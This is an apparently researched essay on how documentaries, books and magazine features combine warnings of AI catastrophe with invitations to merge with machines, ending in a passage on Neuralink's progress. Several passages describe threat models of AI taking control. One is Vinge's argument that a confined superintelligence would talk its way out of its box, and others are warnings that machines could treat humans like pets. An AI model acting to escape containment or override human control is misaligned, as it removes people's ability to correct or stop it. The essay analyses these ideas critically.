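# How popular media present AI risk and the technological singularity

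## What the singularity and AI risk mean

The technological singularity is a predicted point at which machine intelligence passes human intelligence and change becomes too fast or too deep to foresee. Mathematicians and science-fiction writers developed the idea, and documentaries, television programmes, popular-science books and magazine features have since brought it to a much larger public. Many of these accounts combine a warning that machines may destroy or displace humanity with an invitation to merge with machines through brain implants, gradual replacement of brain tissue, or uploading (copying a mind into a computer). An account with both parts is a *combined message*. Speakers use "singularity" for at least three different things and "AI risk" for many more, so judging a combined message requires terms that distinguish these meanings.

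In mathematics a singularity is a point where a function has no defined value, as 1/x has none at x = 0. Physicists use the word for the centre of a black hole. Its use for human history goes back to the mathematician John von Neumann. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) quotes von Neumann's colleague Stan Ulam, who recalled a conversation about how accelerating progress seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race". Vinge thought that von Neumann had ordinary technical progress in mind, and the term came to include superhuman machines a little later.

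### Good's intelligence explosion

In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), the statistician I. J. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design a better machine than any person could. That machine could design a better one still, and human intelligence would fall far behind. Good called this an "intelligence explosion". He concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine is the last invention people need ever make, provided the machine is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

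Most of this follows from the definition, but the step from "can design a better machine" to "explosion" needs evidence, because each improvement might be harder to find than the one before. In a toy model, a machine's intelligence I grows at a rate proportional to I raised to some power p. If p is below 1, growth continues but each doubling takes longer than the last. If p equals 1, growth is exponential. If p is above 1, each doubling takes less time than the last and I becomes infinite at a finite date, which is a singularity in the mathematical sense. The definition of ultraintelligence doesn't determine p. Sandberg (2009), in *An overview of models of technological singularity*, found that in current models even small increasing returns tend to produce radical growth, so the outcome depends heavily on whether returns increase. It also depends on what the machines can improve. Forethought's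 *Three types of intelligence explosion* distinguishes a loop that needs only better software, one that also needs better chip designs, and one that needs better chip factories too, where the delays are longest.

Good was mostly hopeful. He began by saying that human survival depends on building such a machine early. He cited an estimate that the economist John Maynard Keynes had been worth at least 100,000 million pounds to the world, and proposed that the machine would be worth a "megakeynes", a million times as much, though he admitted that "the sign is uncertain". He also wrote that the human race might become redundant. He had been blunter in a 1959 report, which Stafforini quotes in an online collection of quotations. In it, Good expected the explosion to lead either to a utopia or to the extermination of the human race, depending on how the machines handled it. He also thought it more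 likely than not that someone would build the machine in the twentieth century, but nobody did.

### Vinge's warning and his alternative

Vernor Vinge, a mathematician at San Diego State University who also wrote science fiction, presented his paper in March 1993 at a symposium co-sponsored by NASA. He opened it by forecasting superhuman intelligence within thirty years and added, "Shortly after, the human era will be ended." Later in the paper, he wrote that he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030.

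Vernor Vinge built on Good's idea of an intelligence explosion by comparing humans with animals. Humans can work through possibilities in their heads far faster than natural selection can test them, and no animal could have foreseen the results. Vinge argued that if other minds outpaced humans by a similar margin, humans would be just as unable to foresee what followed. He therefore defined the singularity as "a point where our models must be discarded and a new reality rules".

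Vinge also thought Good worried too little about controlling such a machine, which he said would be no more humankind's tool than humans are the tools of rabbits. He argued that locking it up would fail because a prisoner who thought a million times faster than his jailers would eventually talk his way out. He expected built-in rules to fail too, since rules strict enough to be safe would make the machine less capable, and competitors would prefer a version without them. He thought life after such machines arrived could be "pretty bad". Physical extinction was one possibility, but he doubted it was the scariest, given how people treat animals.

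Vinge then proposed reaching superhuman intelligence by enhancing people, an approach he called Intelligence Amplification, because he thought evolution had already solved the hardest problems there. Some of his projects were modest, such as chess tournaments for teams of humans and computers, or network access away from a desk. Others involved direct links to the nervous system. He thought a connection carrying 100 bits per second would help stroke patients who could otherwise only pick from menus, and that one into the optic nerve might carry about a million bits per second if anyone could place the electrodes precisely enough. His most extravagant hope was that humans "would become their own successors". His 1993 paper thus both warned about superhuman intelligence and invited people to pursue it.

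Vinge wrote that he had hoped to find a clearly safer approach to the singularity in amplifying human intelligence, but had not found one and was sure only that it might give people more options. One of his reviewers had pointed out that amplifying individuals would create "a rather sinister elite". Vinge added that humans evolved to treat competition as deadly, so a mind built from scratch might turn out kinder than an enhanced person. Even a good outcome troubled him, because a mind that keeps growing forever may end up with little sympathy for the person it started as. Accounts that repeat his warning and his alternative without these doubts overstate what he claimed.

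### Kurzweil's merger, and a word that slides

Popular accounts tend to repeat the definition that the American inventor Ray Kurzweil gave in *The Six Epochs*, the first chapter of *The Singularity Is Near* (2005). He described a future period in which the pace of technological change is "so rapid, its impact so deep, that human life will be irreversibly transformed". This definition does not require people to merge with machines. Two pages later, however, he called the singularity "the culmination of the merger of our biological thinking and existence with our technology", after which no distinction between human and machine will remain. In his next book on the subject, *The Singularity is Nearer* (2024), Kurzweil makes the merger part of the definition. He predicts that layers of virtual neurons in remote computers will extend the brain, and says this is what he means by the Singularity.

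The word therefore covers three claims:

- **Runaway self-improvement:** machines design better machines in accelerating steps.
- **A horizon:** beyond some point nobody can predict what happens.
- **Merging:** human minds and machines become one thing.

Self-improving machines, an unpredictable future, and the merging of people with machines could each happen without the others. Machines could improve themselves while people stay as they are. A war could make the next century impossible to predict without any intelligent machine being involved. People could also live with brain implants for generations without an intelligence explosion.

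Specialists have tried to keep these ideas apart, with mixed success. Yudkowsky (2007), of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies dangers from advanced AI, divided ideas of the singularity into accelerating change, the event horizon and the intelligence explosion. The Alignment Forum, a website for research on AI safety, associates these with Kurzweil, Vinge and Good respectively. Merging is not on the list. *Models of singularity* (2011) has a longer list, with separate entries for an intelligence explosion and for the emergence of superintelligence alone. This distinction is sensible because engineers might build a superhuman machine that never improves itself. Yet *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, by Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues, treats the singularity of Vinge and Kurzweil as a later name for Good's explosion.

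Even people who list the different senses of "singularity" can run them together, so a broadcaster certainly can. One paragraph of Kurzweil's 2005 chapter moves through three senses. He first describes the singularity as the nearly vertical stretch of an exponential curve, conceding that the growth stays finite and the curve has no real break. He then says that from "our currently limited framework" the event looks like an abrupt break, which makes the singularity a horizon, a limit on what we can know. Finally, he points to the word "currently", explains that our ability to understand will itself change, and makes a forecast about our brains: "We will become vastly smarter as we merge with our technology." Evidence for the curve, such as the falling price of computing, is hardly evidence for that forecast, which depends on surgery, neuroscience and what people will consent to.

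Kurzweil does connect these with an argument. He expects thinking to move onto faster hardware because unaided humans would be too slow to keep the acceleration going, and he expects people who move with it to see what the rest cannot. Readers of the whole book can examine that argument and reject it, but shorter formats give them less of it to examine. *Reinventing humanity* (Kurzweil, 2006), an essay in the magazine *The Futurist*, goes from the pace of change to the "merger of man and machine" within about three sentences.

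Retellings can also leave out part of the warning. Kurzweil uses Good's definition as an epigraph but puts a full stop after "the last invention that man need ever make", omitting Good's condition that the machine be docile. Vinge had included the condition when he quoted Good. Kurzweil does say in the same chapter that the singularity will amplify people's ability to act on their destructive inclinations.

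### Extinction and loss of control

"AI risk" can mean anything from a faulty credit score to human extinction. The warnings in singularity accounts mostly concern *existential risk*, the risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. The second part of this definition might well cover a world in which people live on comfortably but can never again decide anything important.

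Extinction means that nobody is left. Loss of control means that people can no longer correct, stop or overrule the machines, whether or not they survive. *AI Risk & Opportunity* (Muehlhauser, 2012), a timeline of early arguments, quotes the computing pioneer Alan Turing, who wrote in 1951 that "we should have to expect the machines to take control". His forecast leaves open whether anyone dies. Kurzweil ends his chapter with an invented conversation that describes a loss of control without extinction. When a woman from 2004 hears that the machines of the future will revere their biological heritage, she answers, "I'll be your revered pet," and adds that this is "not what I had in mind."

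AI could cause a catastrophe without anyone losing control of it. For example, someone might use an obedient AI system to design a disease that kills everyone. If a company loses control of a system for a weekend, the accident may be serious, but it does not threaten humanity's long-term prospects unless the loss becomes permanent or causes something else that is. Survey questions about "AI risk" in general often miss these differences. A respondent who says she worries about AI may expect it to kill her, control her or only take her job.

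### Frames and survey experiments

A *frame* selects and emphasizes parts of an issue so that one way of understanding it stands out. Good and Vinge both described machines that build better machines, but Good began with the claim that human survival depends on them, and Vinge began with the end of the human era. Someone who read only Good's opening might well view AI research differently from someone who read only Vinge's, though the underlying forecasts are nearly the same. Researchers call such a difference in belief, concern or policy preference a *framing effect*.

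Researchers usually measure the effect of a text or image with a *survey experiment*, a survey that shows different texts or images to different respondents at random. If 1,000 people take part, for example, a computer might assign each of them, with equal probability, to read either a warning about AI or a neutral article about it. Everyone then answers the same questions. Because chance alone decided who read what, the two groups should be alike on average in age, politics, education and earlier worries about technology, and even in traits that nobody thought to ask about. If 55% of one group and 45% of the other then call AI a serious danger, the difference in what they read is the likely cause. With 500 people in each group, a gap of less than about six percentage points is hard to distinguish from chance.

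Random assignment makes the groups comparable, but it does not make the 1,000 people representative of a country. It also cannot show that an answer given a minute after reading will last until the following week or lead anyone to act. The result also depends on what the other group read. If one group sees a warning plus an offer of merger and the other sees neither, any difference between them could come from the warning, the offer or the combination. Separating these effects takes four groups, who see the warning, the offer, both or neither.

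A cheaper method is to survey a film's audience about AI before and after a screening. Suppose the share who call AI a serious danger rises from 40% to 55%. Some of that rise may have other causes. Answering the first questionnaire may have set people thinking, and some will have guessed what the organisers hoped to hear. If weeks pass between the two surveys, the news may have changed, and viewers who disliked the film may not complete the second one. A control group that answers both questionnaires but watches something else is exposed to many of the same influences, so comparing the two groups gives a better estimate of the film's effect. If the control group's figure rises from 40% to 50%, the film accounts for only about five of the fifteen points.

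## How documentaries and books join a warning to an invitation to merge

Since Vinge's paper, film-makers and journalists have combined the warning of catastrophe with the invitation to merge with machines in several ways. The warning is usually easy to spot, but the invitation is harder because hardly anyone tells viewers outright to get a brain implant. More often, a narrator or copywriter invites the audience to merge by presenting it as something they should want or will need.

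Many accounts contain only the warning or only the promise. In November 2026 Meta's chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, warned that people might lose control of a superintelligence. Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* reported his post alongside demands for new laws, including a call from Congresswoman Yassamin Ansari to pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence. The article is only a warning, because the remedies it presents are legislation and safer engineering. An example of the promise alone is *The mind becomes readable*, by Amazon's chief technology officer, Werner Vogels. He expects brain interfaces that need no surgery to become part of daily life by the end of the decade. He argues that the devices could help people, for example by letting someone who cannot speak talk with friends. He worries that reluctance will be an obstacle, noting that in a 2024 YouGov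 survey only one person in five would consider a brain implant, and only 11% in the United States.

An even-handed debate is harder to tell apart from a combined message, because it may also include both a frightened speaker and an enthusiastic one. The difference is which positions are represented. In a fair debate about merging, someone competent argues that people should not build such machines, cannot build them, or could live well among them without an implant. If the two speakers instead agree that the machines are coming and disagree only about how things will turn out, a viewer who believes them both has heard one recommendation, which is to merge. The distinction is a matter of degree, and several of the cases below fall in between.

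### Danger first, merger as the way out

The most direct way to join the warning to the invitation is to present the danger as the reason to merge. Elon Musk founded the brain-implant company Neuralink in 2016. A year later, he argued that people will have to connect their brains to technology to avoid "being left behind and being effectively useless, or like a pet" (Forlini, 2026, *Inside the race to put computers in the human brain*). The woman in Kurzweil's invented conversation had the same worry about becoming a pet. In *Welcome to the singularity*, Kahn (2026) reports that Musk and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, both see merging as the only hope of controlling superintelligent machines.

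The argument is roughly that machines will outstrip unaided people, who will then lose their usefulness or their control over the machines, so people should merge with machines to keep up. The more alarming the warning, the more attractive an implant becomes. But keeping people useful doesn't necessarily keep them in control. An implant that made an office worker much faster might keep her in a job without giving anyone a way to stop a superintelligent machine.

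Print leaves more room for this argument and for an answer to it. *Why the Future Doesn't Need Us*, which Bill Joy published in *Wired* magazine in 2000, discusses merging but is simply a warning. Joy, a cofounder of the computer company Sun Microsystems and its chief scientist at the time, feared genetic engineering, nanotechnology and robotics because their products might copy themselves, so a single accident or malicious person could do enormous damage. He knew about the proposal to merge, having read part of a Kurzweil book before publication, but it did not reassure him. He doubted that the result of moving a mind into a machine would still be human. He proposed relinquishment, meaning that people should give up developing the most dangerous technologies and stop pursuing certain kinds of knowledge.

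Kurzweil answered Joy in the 2005 book, in a chapter on promise and peril. He conceded most of the dangers but opposed giving up whole fields of research, arguing that this would deny people cures and drive the work underground. He accepted narrow prohibitions and wanted much more work on defences. He also argued that AI more capable than people will reflect human values because it will be embedded in human bodies and brains. Kurzweil does move from danger to merger, but he first considers not building the machines and gives reasons against it. Readers can check those reasons, which is an advantage over most of the films.

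On the jacket of Kurzweil's *The Singularity Is Near*, Joy recommends the book to people who, like himself, differ from Kurzweil "on the balance of promise and peril". Joy had wanted people to stop some of this research, so his generous endorsement makes the disagreement sound milder than it was. Even a short feature can include objections. When Kurzweil condensed his case for *The Futurist* in 2006, five other writers published responses, and he replied to one of them.

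Television has less room. In November 2007 the physicist Michio Kaku presented *Visions of the Future*, a three-part BBC Four series whose first episode dealt with AI. According to the archive page for the series, which gives the length of each segment, Kaku spends the first 36 minutes on self-driving cars, glasses connected to the internet, virtual worlds, and robots that learn to see and walk. He then spends under seven minutes on robots with emotions and robots that "may develop their own agenda", with the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky and with Yudkowsky. Merging comes next and takes up fourteen minutes, nearly a quarter of the programme.

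That order is consistent with presenting a danger and then a remedy. The title of the first merging segment also mentions "the right kind of intelligent machines" and "our own enhanced intelligence", and describes them as "both choices we have". These sound like two remedies, one of which doesn't alter human brains. But the list of segments shows only their order and length, so it is unclear how closely Kaku's narration connects the robots to the implants.

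The merging segments begin with Diane, a severely depressed patient at the Cleveland Clinic, who became "a whole new person" after doctors gave her a brain pacemaker. Kaku then moves on to chips for memory and vision, and a "thinking chip" that Kurzweil expects by the 2040s. Relieving depression with electrical pulses is very far from adding thoughts to a healthy brain, but showing them within a few minutes of each other makes them seem much closer. Kaku does raise some doubts, asking how many enhancements people can have before they lose the sense of being human, and what happens to those who cannot afford any.

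Even so, the episode fits the definition badly because it contains so little warning, and it is probably best described as a promise with a brief scare in it. The documentary website Thought Maybe, on its page *The Intelligence Revolution* (2007), calls the episode "extolling and largely non-critical". The summary on Kaku's own website, *The Science Channel* (2008), mentions no danger at all and places merging "in the ultimate stage of mastery". Mastery is the theme of the whole series. As Physics World explains in a sceptical review, Kaku took the twentieth century to be an age of discovery and the twenty-first to be an age of control over matter, life and intelligence. In that account, merging is more the high point of progress than an escape from anything.

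### An advocate set against an opponent

A documentary can also have one person give the warning and another the invitation. The BBC science series *Horizon* did this in "Human v2.0", which BBC Two broadcast on 24 October 2006. The programme's listing begins with a prediction that computers will equal the human brain by 2029. According to the listing, some people think this means downloading their minds and living indefinitely, while others think it means the destruction of the human race. The listing adds, "Both sides agree, though, that this moment is inevitable," which leaves them little to debate. A University of Auckland catalogue entry describes the same two camps, under "Some believe" and "Others fear", and neither camp doubts the prediction.

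The film's producer wrote an article for the BBC News website, *Introducing humans version 2.0*, on the day of the broadcast (Van der Pool, 2006). It begins with Kurzweil, who was taking 250 pills a day in the hope of living until 2029. It then describes laboratory work on a rat that a scientist steers by radio, monkeys that move robotic arms by thought, and two paralysed men with experimental brain sensors. One of the men, Erik Ramsey, could make just a few basic sounds through a computer. The article ends with a warning from Hugo de Garis, a computer scientist who designed neural networks. He expected "artilects" (artificial intellects) millions of times more intelligent than people, which might treat humans "like mosquitoes".

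Van der Pool joins the two halves by claiming that de Garis thinks "these inroads in to the mind threaten oblivion". But the danger de Garis describes has nothing to do with Ramsey's sensor. Artilects are separate machines that could wipe people out whether or not anybody had an implant, and giving every paralysed patient a brain sensor would not bring artilects any closer. The article doesn't point out that its hope and its fear concern different technologies.

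Andrew Orlowski hated the film. In *BBC abandons science* (2006), his review for the technology news site The Register, he called the main speakers "four cranks" and complained that Kurzweil's claims went unchallenged. In a longer version of the review, *With Horizon, the BBC abandons science*, he argued that the producers had met the BBC's duty of balance with a "sock puppet", a man who accepted the whole prediction and merely thought it was bad news. He wrote that the BBC had cast de Garis "in the Bill Joy role". But de Garis was a much milder critic than Joy, who wanted people to abandon dangerous research. According to van der Pool, de Garis was "deeply conflicted" about a future he was helping to create.

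The film does include opposition to the technology itself, but associates it with a murderer. Orlowski quotes the narrator: "So threatening is this future scenario one man has killed to prevent it happening." The man was Theodore Kaczynski, the Unabomber, who killed three people with home-made bombs. According to Orlowski, Kaczynski never mentions the singularity or a fusion of biology with technology in his manifesto.

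Orlowski meant to mock, and he chose his quotations to fit. The summary in Wellcome Collection's *Human version 2.0* (2006) is kinder. It describes experts from several fields, many of whom are sceptical and fearful of fusing biology and technology too closely. So the film may have contained more resistance than Orlowski showed, but neither text suggests that anyone in the film made a reasoned case for not building the machines.

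In *Transcendent Man*, first shown in 2009, Barry Ptolemy follows Kurzweil around the world and interviews several people who disagree with him. William Hurlbut, a physician at Stanford University, warns of tragedy. De Garis appears again and forecasts an "Artilect War" between people who want to build godlike machines and people who want to prevent it. Kevin Warwick, a professor of cybernetics at the University of Reading, expresses both the invitation and the warning. He supports the singularity but also thinks that humans might end up subservient to machines.

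Ptolemy tells the story of Kurzweil's longing to bring back his dead father, his fight against an illness, and his inventions, including a reading device for blind people. These critics mostly just state opinions, which puts them at a disadvantage that has little to do with their arguments. David Cowan, a venture capitalist, described the effect in an admiring review for MIT Technology Review. He wrote that Hurlbut and a professor from a Chinese university (evidently de Garis) at first seemed "so much more grounded than Kurzweil", but that as they went on, the audience began to wonder who the madman was. By the end, the professor was "rambling on" about a world war over robots, and Hurlbut had explained that he was a Christian, which Cowan took as proof of bias.

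Cowan was hardly a neutral viewer, since Ethan Kurzweil had invited him to the screening, and he gives only his own impression of what the audience thought. But his account is plausible. An opponent's extravagant warning can make an advocate look moderate, even if the advocate is predicting the end of death.

*Plug & Pray* (2010), by the German director Jens Schanze, at first seems to have the same arrangement. Kurzweil and the Japanese roboticist Hiroshi Ishiguro speak for intelligent machines, and Kurzweil's side includes the merging of man and machine and the hope of eternal life. Schanze sets Joseph Weizenbaum, a former professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), against them. Weizenbaum wrote ELIZA, a program that imitated conversation, in the 1960s and later became one of the harshest critics of his field. He died in March 2008, while Schanze was making the film.

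Weizenbaum objects to society's boundless faith in technology, including the belief that it can save anyone from death, whereas de Garis shares that faith but dreads the result. A viewer whom Weizenbaum convinces has no reason to accept an invitation to merge. The film therefore fits the definition poorly. Its main warning concerns people's attitudes more than a catastrophe that AI might cause, and it is much closer to a debate because Schanze pairs the speaker who makes the invitation with a serious critic.

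Frank Theys's *TechnoCalyps* (2006), a three-part Belgian documentary, is hard to classify for another reason. The title combines "technology" and "apocalypse", but Theys's thesis is that genetics, robotics, AI and nanotechnology are converging on a way for humanity to transcend its limits. The 156-minute film has about forty speakers, including Kurzweil, Minsky and de Garis, as well as critics of technology such as the historian David Noble and the writer Kirkpatrick Sale. There is no single advocate or opponent among them. The film contains both a warning and an invitation to merge, but calling it a combined message on that basis alone would stretch the term.

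### A double question that leaves the choice to the viewer

Some accounts begin or end with a question to the audience about which future to expect. The introduction to *Playboy*'s feature *The Singularity*, from early 2010, has one question about enhancing our minds to gain "a peek at immortality" and another about finding ourselves among "a superintelligent army of machines". The opening scene is only about immortality. At a conference in New York, the philosopher David Chalmers wonders whether someone who uploads his mind would still be the same person. He recommends uploading it neuron by neuron, while staying conscious.

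Apple TV's description of Doug Wolens's documentary *The Singularity* (2012) ends with a similar pair of questions: whether we will "sacrifice our humanity to gain something greater" and whether we will "engineer our own demise".

Anyone who picks an answer to questions like these accepts that one of the two outcomes will happen, even though the writer seems to claim nothing and leaves the verdict to the audience. The choice excludes a future in which people remain much as they are, with useful machines that never threaten them. Writing "Will we?" instead of "Should we?" also makes the answer a forecast rather than a decision, so viewers can only wait to see whether it comes true.

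Wolens's film is broader than that ending suggests. He arranged his interviews by topic, including the regulation of technology. In *The Singularity*, a review for the magazine *Video Librarian*, Cassady reports that several speakers think Kurzweil ignores how messily science and society develop, at a time when engineers could barely build a robot as self-guided as a small insect. The "true anti-Kurzweil" is the environmental writer Bill McKibben, who thinks the enthusiasts are immature and afraid of death, and who would prefer less technology. With McKibben in it, the film comes fairly close to an even-handed debate, and the double question comes from the advertising rather than the film itself.

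### Two film descriptions, clause by clause

Advertising still deserves a close reading, since people who scroll past a film will have read only its description. The table goes through Apple TV's descriptions of *Transcendent Man* (2011) and *The Singularity* (2012) in order, omitting clauses that merely introduce Kurzweil, Wolens and the interviewees.

| Film | Content of the clause | Asserted or asked? | Who acts? |
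|---|---|---|---|
| *Transcendent Man* | Technology will change so fast that we will have to enhance ourselves with AI to keep up | Asserted, inside a definition of the singularity | Technology changes and "we" must respond |
| *Transcendent Man* | A new civilization will dawn, with people billions of times more intelligent and no clear line between human and machine | Attributed to Kurzweil as a prediction | Nobody |
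| *Transcendent Man* | Ageing and illness will be reversed, hunger and poverty solved, death cured | Asserted, with no "Ray predicts" in the sentence | Nobody, until "we" cure death |
| *Transcendent Man* | The dangers far outweigh the benefits, and we may be unable to control conscious machines | Attributed to critics | Machines become conscious and "we" may fail |
| *Transcendent Man* | The film will change how you look at life, death and your future | Asserted | The film |
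| *The Singularity* | Within decades we will be able to create superhuman AI, bioengineer our species and redesign matter | Asserted | "We" |
| *The Singularity* | These technologies will change what it means to be human | Taken for granted in a question about how | The technologies |
| *The Singularity* | We become more like machines, and machines more like us | Supposed, in an "if" clause | "We" and the machines |
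| *The Singularity* | We give up our humanity for something greater, or we bring about our own end | Asked | "We" |

The first clause about *Transcendent Man* matters most. It supposedly just explains what the singularity is, but it includes the conclusion that people "will have to" enhance themselves. That claim doesn't belong in a definition, because readers tend to accept definitions so they can keep reading. Kurzweil's best-known definition, which describes rapid change and deep impact, includes no such requirement.

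The copywriter also words the promises more firmly than the warning. Poverty, illness and death "will" end, while people "may" lose control of the machines. But the critics are "pointing out" the apocalyptic implications, which lends them some authority, because people normally point out things that are true. The copywriter never has the critics doubt the timetable. Their objection starts with "once machines achieve consciousness", which concedes that machines will. Consciousness is also an odd condition to attach to the danger, since Good and Vinge were worried about what a machine could do, and a machine without feelings could be just as hard to switch off.

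Neither description names anyone who builds AI or mentions companies, investors or governments. The second is somewhat better, because "we" create the AIs and "we" engineer our own demise, but that "we" includes laboratory engineers, viewers, and billions of people who have no say in the matter. If the copywriter had named the builders, the obvious question would have been whether they should build machines more intelligent than people, and who could stop them. Neither description raises that question. Strictly speaking, the one for *The Singularity* leaves room for it, since being able to create such an AI is different from creating one, but the double question that follows rules it out.

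### Fortune's singularity package

By November 2026, when the business magazine *Fortune* published a set of articles titled "Welcome to the Singularity", several technology executives were saying that the singularity had already begun. In the lead feature, Kahn quotes the founders of the payments company Stripe, who date its start to 1 January that year, and Altman, who expects it to be "incredible, hugely positive, awesome for the world". Kahn is more careful, and thinks that the acceleration is not in doubt but that whether people are in a singularity may be a matter of interpretation. He also writes of an "unnerving sense of vertigo" and a feeling that the technology is moving too fast to control. In his short history of the word, he calls merging a "twist" that Kurzweil added to Vinge's idea, though Vinge had already suggested something close to it. Kahn reports the view that merging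 is the only hope, which combines the warning with the invitation, but he attributes it to Musk and Altman and does not endorse it.

Fortune's *Will AI ever attain consciousness?* (2026), another page in the package, raises the idea of merging more openly than the film descriptions do. One section is headed "Can we merge our brains with AI? Should we?" The second question leaves room for a reader to answer no, and the section includes one reply from each side. Kurzweil says that expanding how we think is "the definition of humans", which would answer "should we?" by definition. As evidence that we can, he points out that people have already put language inside a machine, though that machine is outside anyone's head. The philosopher Susan Schneider objects that a heavily enhanced person might no longer be the same person.

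The editors also identify Kurzweil as an adviser to Subsense, a company that develops brain–computer interfaces, devices through which a brain and a computer exchange signals. *AI visionary Ray Kurzweil is joining a Silicon Valley startup* (Oreskovic, 2026) describes the September event where Subsense announced his appointment. The company wants people to inhale charged nanoparticles through the nose. A cap with magnetic coils would then steer the particles inside the brain and use them to stimulate neurons or read their activity. At the event, Kurzweil said that "ultimately we want to merge [the smartphone] with the brain". Subsense was then doing some experiments on mice, and the cap on display was a non-working mock-up. The word "advisor" on the November page tells readers that Kurzweil has a connection to the business, but not how far the product is from use in humans.

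Forlini's article in the same package fits the definition badly because it warns against merging itself, which gives readers a reason to refuse the invitation. She describes about 26 people with Neuralink implants, all severely disabled, and notes that no brain implant is yet on sale in the United States. She also reports Musk's argument that people must connect to keep up, but the dangers she dwells on come from the implants. Nita Farahany, a professor at Duke University, tells her that thoughts and feelings are a person's "last space of true privacy", and that companies might know what products people want before those people do. Employers might record when a worker's mind wanders.

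Mediafax's *„Profetul” singularității*, a Romanian report from the previous month, has a more drastic version of the same problem. It says Kurzweil expects tiny robots to enter the brain through the capillaries and help multiply human intelligence a million times by 2045. It then describes an extreme scenario in which robots escape control and consume organic matter to copy themselves. Both rely on the same kind of technology, so someone who took the warning seriously could hardly treat the merger as a way out.

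It is also unclear whether a package like *Fortune*'s should count as one account. Somebody who reads all of it gets executives' excitement, a sense of lost control, Kurzweil's invitation to merge with AI and two kinds of objection. Somebody who follows a link to a single article may get only the sense of lost control or only the talk of implants. The page of opinions has headings on whether AI can be good, whether people can and should merge with it, and whether it will ever be conscious. It has no heading on whether anyone should build superintelligent machines, a question Ansari was putting to Congress in the same month. Altman comes nearest to that question when he says he gets nervous on hearing that people think they have solved alignment (the problem of giving AI the right values) well enough to continue training.

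## The argument for merging with machines

People who recommend merging rarely set out their reasons step by step. Statements by Kurzweil, Musk, Altman and the physicist Stephen Hawking add up to roughly this argument:

1. Machines will become more intelligent than unaided people.
2. Nobody can stop this.
3. People whom machines have surpassed will lose control of them, or at least fall behind.
4. People will be able to merge with machines in time.
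5. The merged being would still be the same person.
6. The merged being would keep control.
7. Therefore, people should merge with machines.

Someone could accept the warning in the first three premises and still think the offer in the next three fails. Premise 2 depends mostly on what companies and governments do, so it is simplest to grant it for now and see whether the rest of the argument works.

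### Where the premises come from

In an interview for the *Daily Telegraph*, Hawking told Highfield (2001) that there was "a real danger that computers will develop intelligence and take over". He thought genetic engineering would be too slow a defence, because people would have to wait about 18 years to see the effect of a changed gene, while computers doubled their speed and memory every 18 months. At that rate, both would grow by a factor of about 4,000 in 18 years. He therefore wanted people to urgently develop direct connections between brains and computers.

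Hawking had said the same to the German magazine *Focus* the month before, but several newspapers reported that he wanted people to change their DNA to keep ahead of computers. Angelica (2001), in *Hawking misquoted on computers taking over*, published his original wording and blamed the error on translation from English into German and back. The Independent also reported him as saying that computers wired to the brain would "remain tools under human control". He had made the weaker claim that linked computers could add to human intelligence instead of opposing it, which they might do without being under human control.

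Premises 2 and 3 are clearest in Altman's 2017 essay *The Merge*. Altman wrote that scientific advances eventually happen if the laws of physics allow them, so superhuman AI is coming "unless we destroy ourselves first". He also argued that two species will come into conflict if both want to be dominant and only one can be, and he therefore called a merge "probably our best-case scenario". Otherwise, he wrote, people might turn out to be the "biological bootloader for digital intelligence". A bootloader is the small program that starts a computer and then hands over to the main software. Hyperdimensional's *Humanity's Next Leap* gives a weaker form of premise 2, that limits on AI would require an unprecedented amount of government surveillance and coercion.

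Altman has since sounded milder. The Nation (2026) contrasts his essay with a message of 1 May 2026, in which he wrote that OpenAI wants to build tools to "augment and elevate people", not replace them. But as recently as 2025 he wrote that "the merge happens slowly", as TechRadar reported. He also has money at stake. According to *The Merge is a Business Plan* (2026), a hostile blog post, OpenAI led a January 2026 investment in Merge Labs, his brain-interface company.

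Musk defends premise 3 in Axios' *Elon Musk* by saying that when humans became much more intelligent than other primates, they pushed the others into small habitats and zoos, and that this is "one possible outcome for us". The comparison is reasonable as a warning, but gorillas did not design humans, whereas engineers have at least some influence over what a machine pursues. Altman's version also holds only if his two species want the same thing. A machine might not aim to dominate anyone, but it could still push people aside if it needed their land or electricity for some other goal.

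Musk also argues, more specifically, that people communicate too slowly. Fortune (2024) reports his view that without an implant, AI will get "bored" waiting for people, who communicate at a few bits per second while it communicates at terabits. "It's like talking to a tree," he said. He proposes a faster link, so his case depends largely on how fast a person could use one.

### Phones, implants, replacement and uploading

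Altman wrote that a merge might mean plugging electrodes into our brains or becoming "really close friends with a chatbot". These are very different kinds of merger, and there are at least two others, uploading and the gradual replacement of brain tissue. Premises 4, 5 and 6 can be true of one kind and false of another, so an argument that switches from one kind to another partway through doesn't work.

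The claim that people have already merged with machines depends on the loosest sense of "merge". Altman's evidence was that phones tell us what to do, social media feeds determine how we feel and search engines decide what we think. If relying on a device counts as merging, people have merged with their phones, and earlier generations had presumably merged with wristwatches and address books. Advising people to merge is then pointless, because they already have. Owning a phone also doesn't show that an implant would be safe or useful, since people can put a phone away or replace it without surgery.

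Altman could answer that the change is gradual, with no sharp line between using a phone and having a chip implanted in the brain. That may be true, but the start and end of a gradual change can still differ enormously.

His examples also count against premise 6, because they describe machines that steer people. He admitted that he found it very hard to resist what the algorithms pushed him to do, and that he had become "extremely addicted to the internet". If this is the merger already under way, it is evidence that merging reduces people's control.

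### What implants could do by late 2026

Neuralink put its first implant into a patient in January 2024. Tesla Mag's *Neuralink* (2026), which draws on the company's own announcements, reports that two years later the trials had 21 participants across four countries and no health regulator had approved the device. Forlini's count of about 26 is from later that year. The implant records neurons in the brain areas that control the hands and arms, and software turns their activity into commands for a cursor or robotic arm.

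Neuralink's brain implant now lets people control a cursor about as fast as with an ordinary mouse. By the company's figures, a person without a disability averages 8 to 10 bits per second with a mouse. In October 2026 it claimed a record of 11.32 for the implant, according to *Курсор научился «телепортироваться», скорость выше, чем у здоровых людей* (2026), and some participants could cut calibration time from ten minutes a day to ten minutes a week. The News International's *Neuralink brain implant trials reach 50,000 hours* reports that the company had trained its software on more than 50,000 hours of participants' recordings, over 9,000 of them from the first patient.

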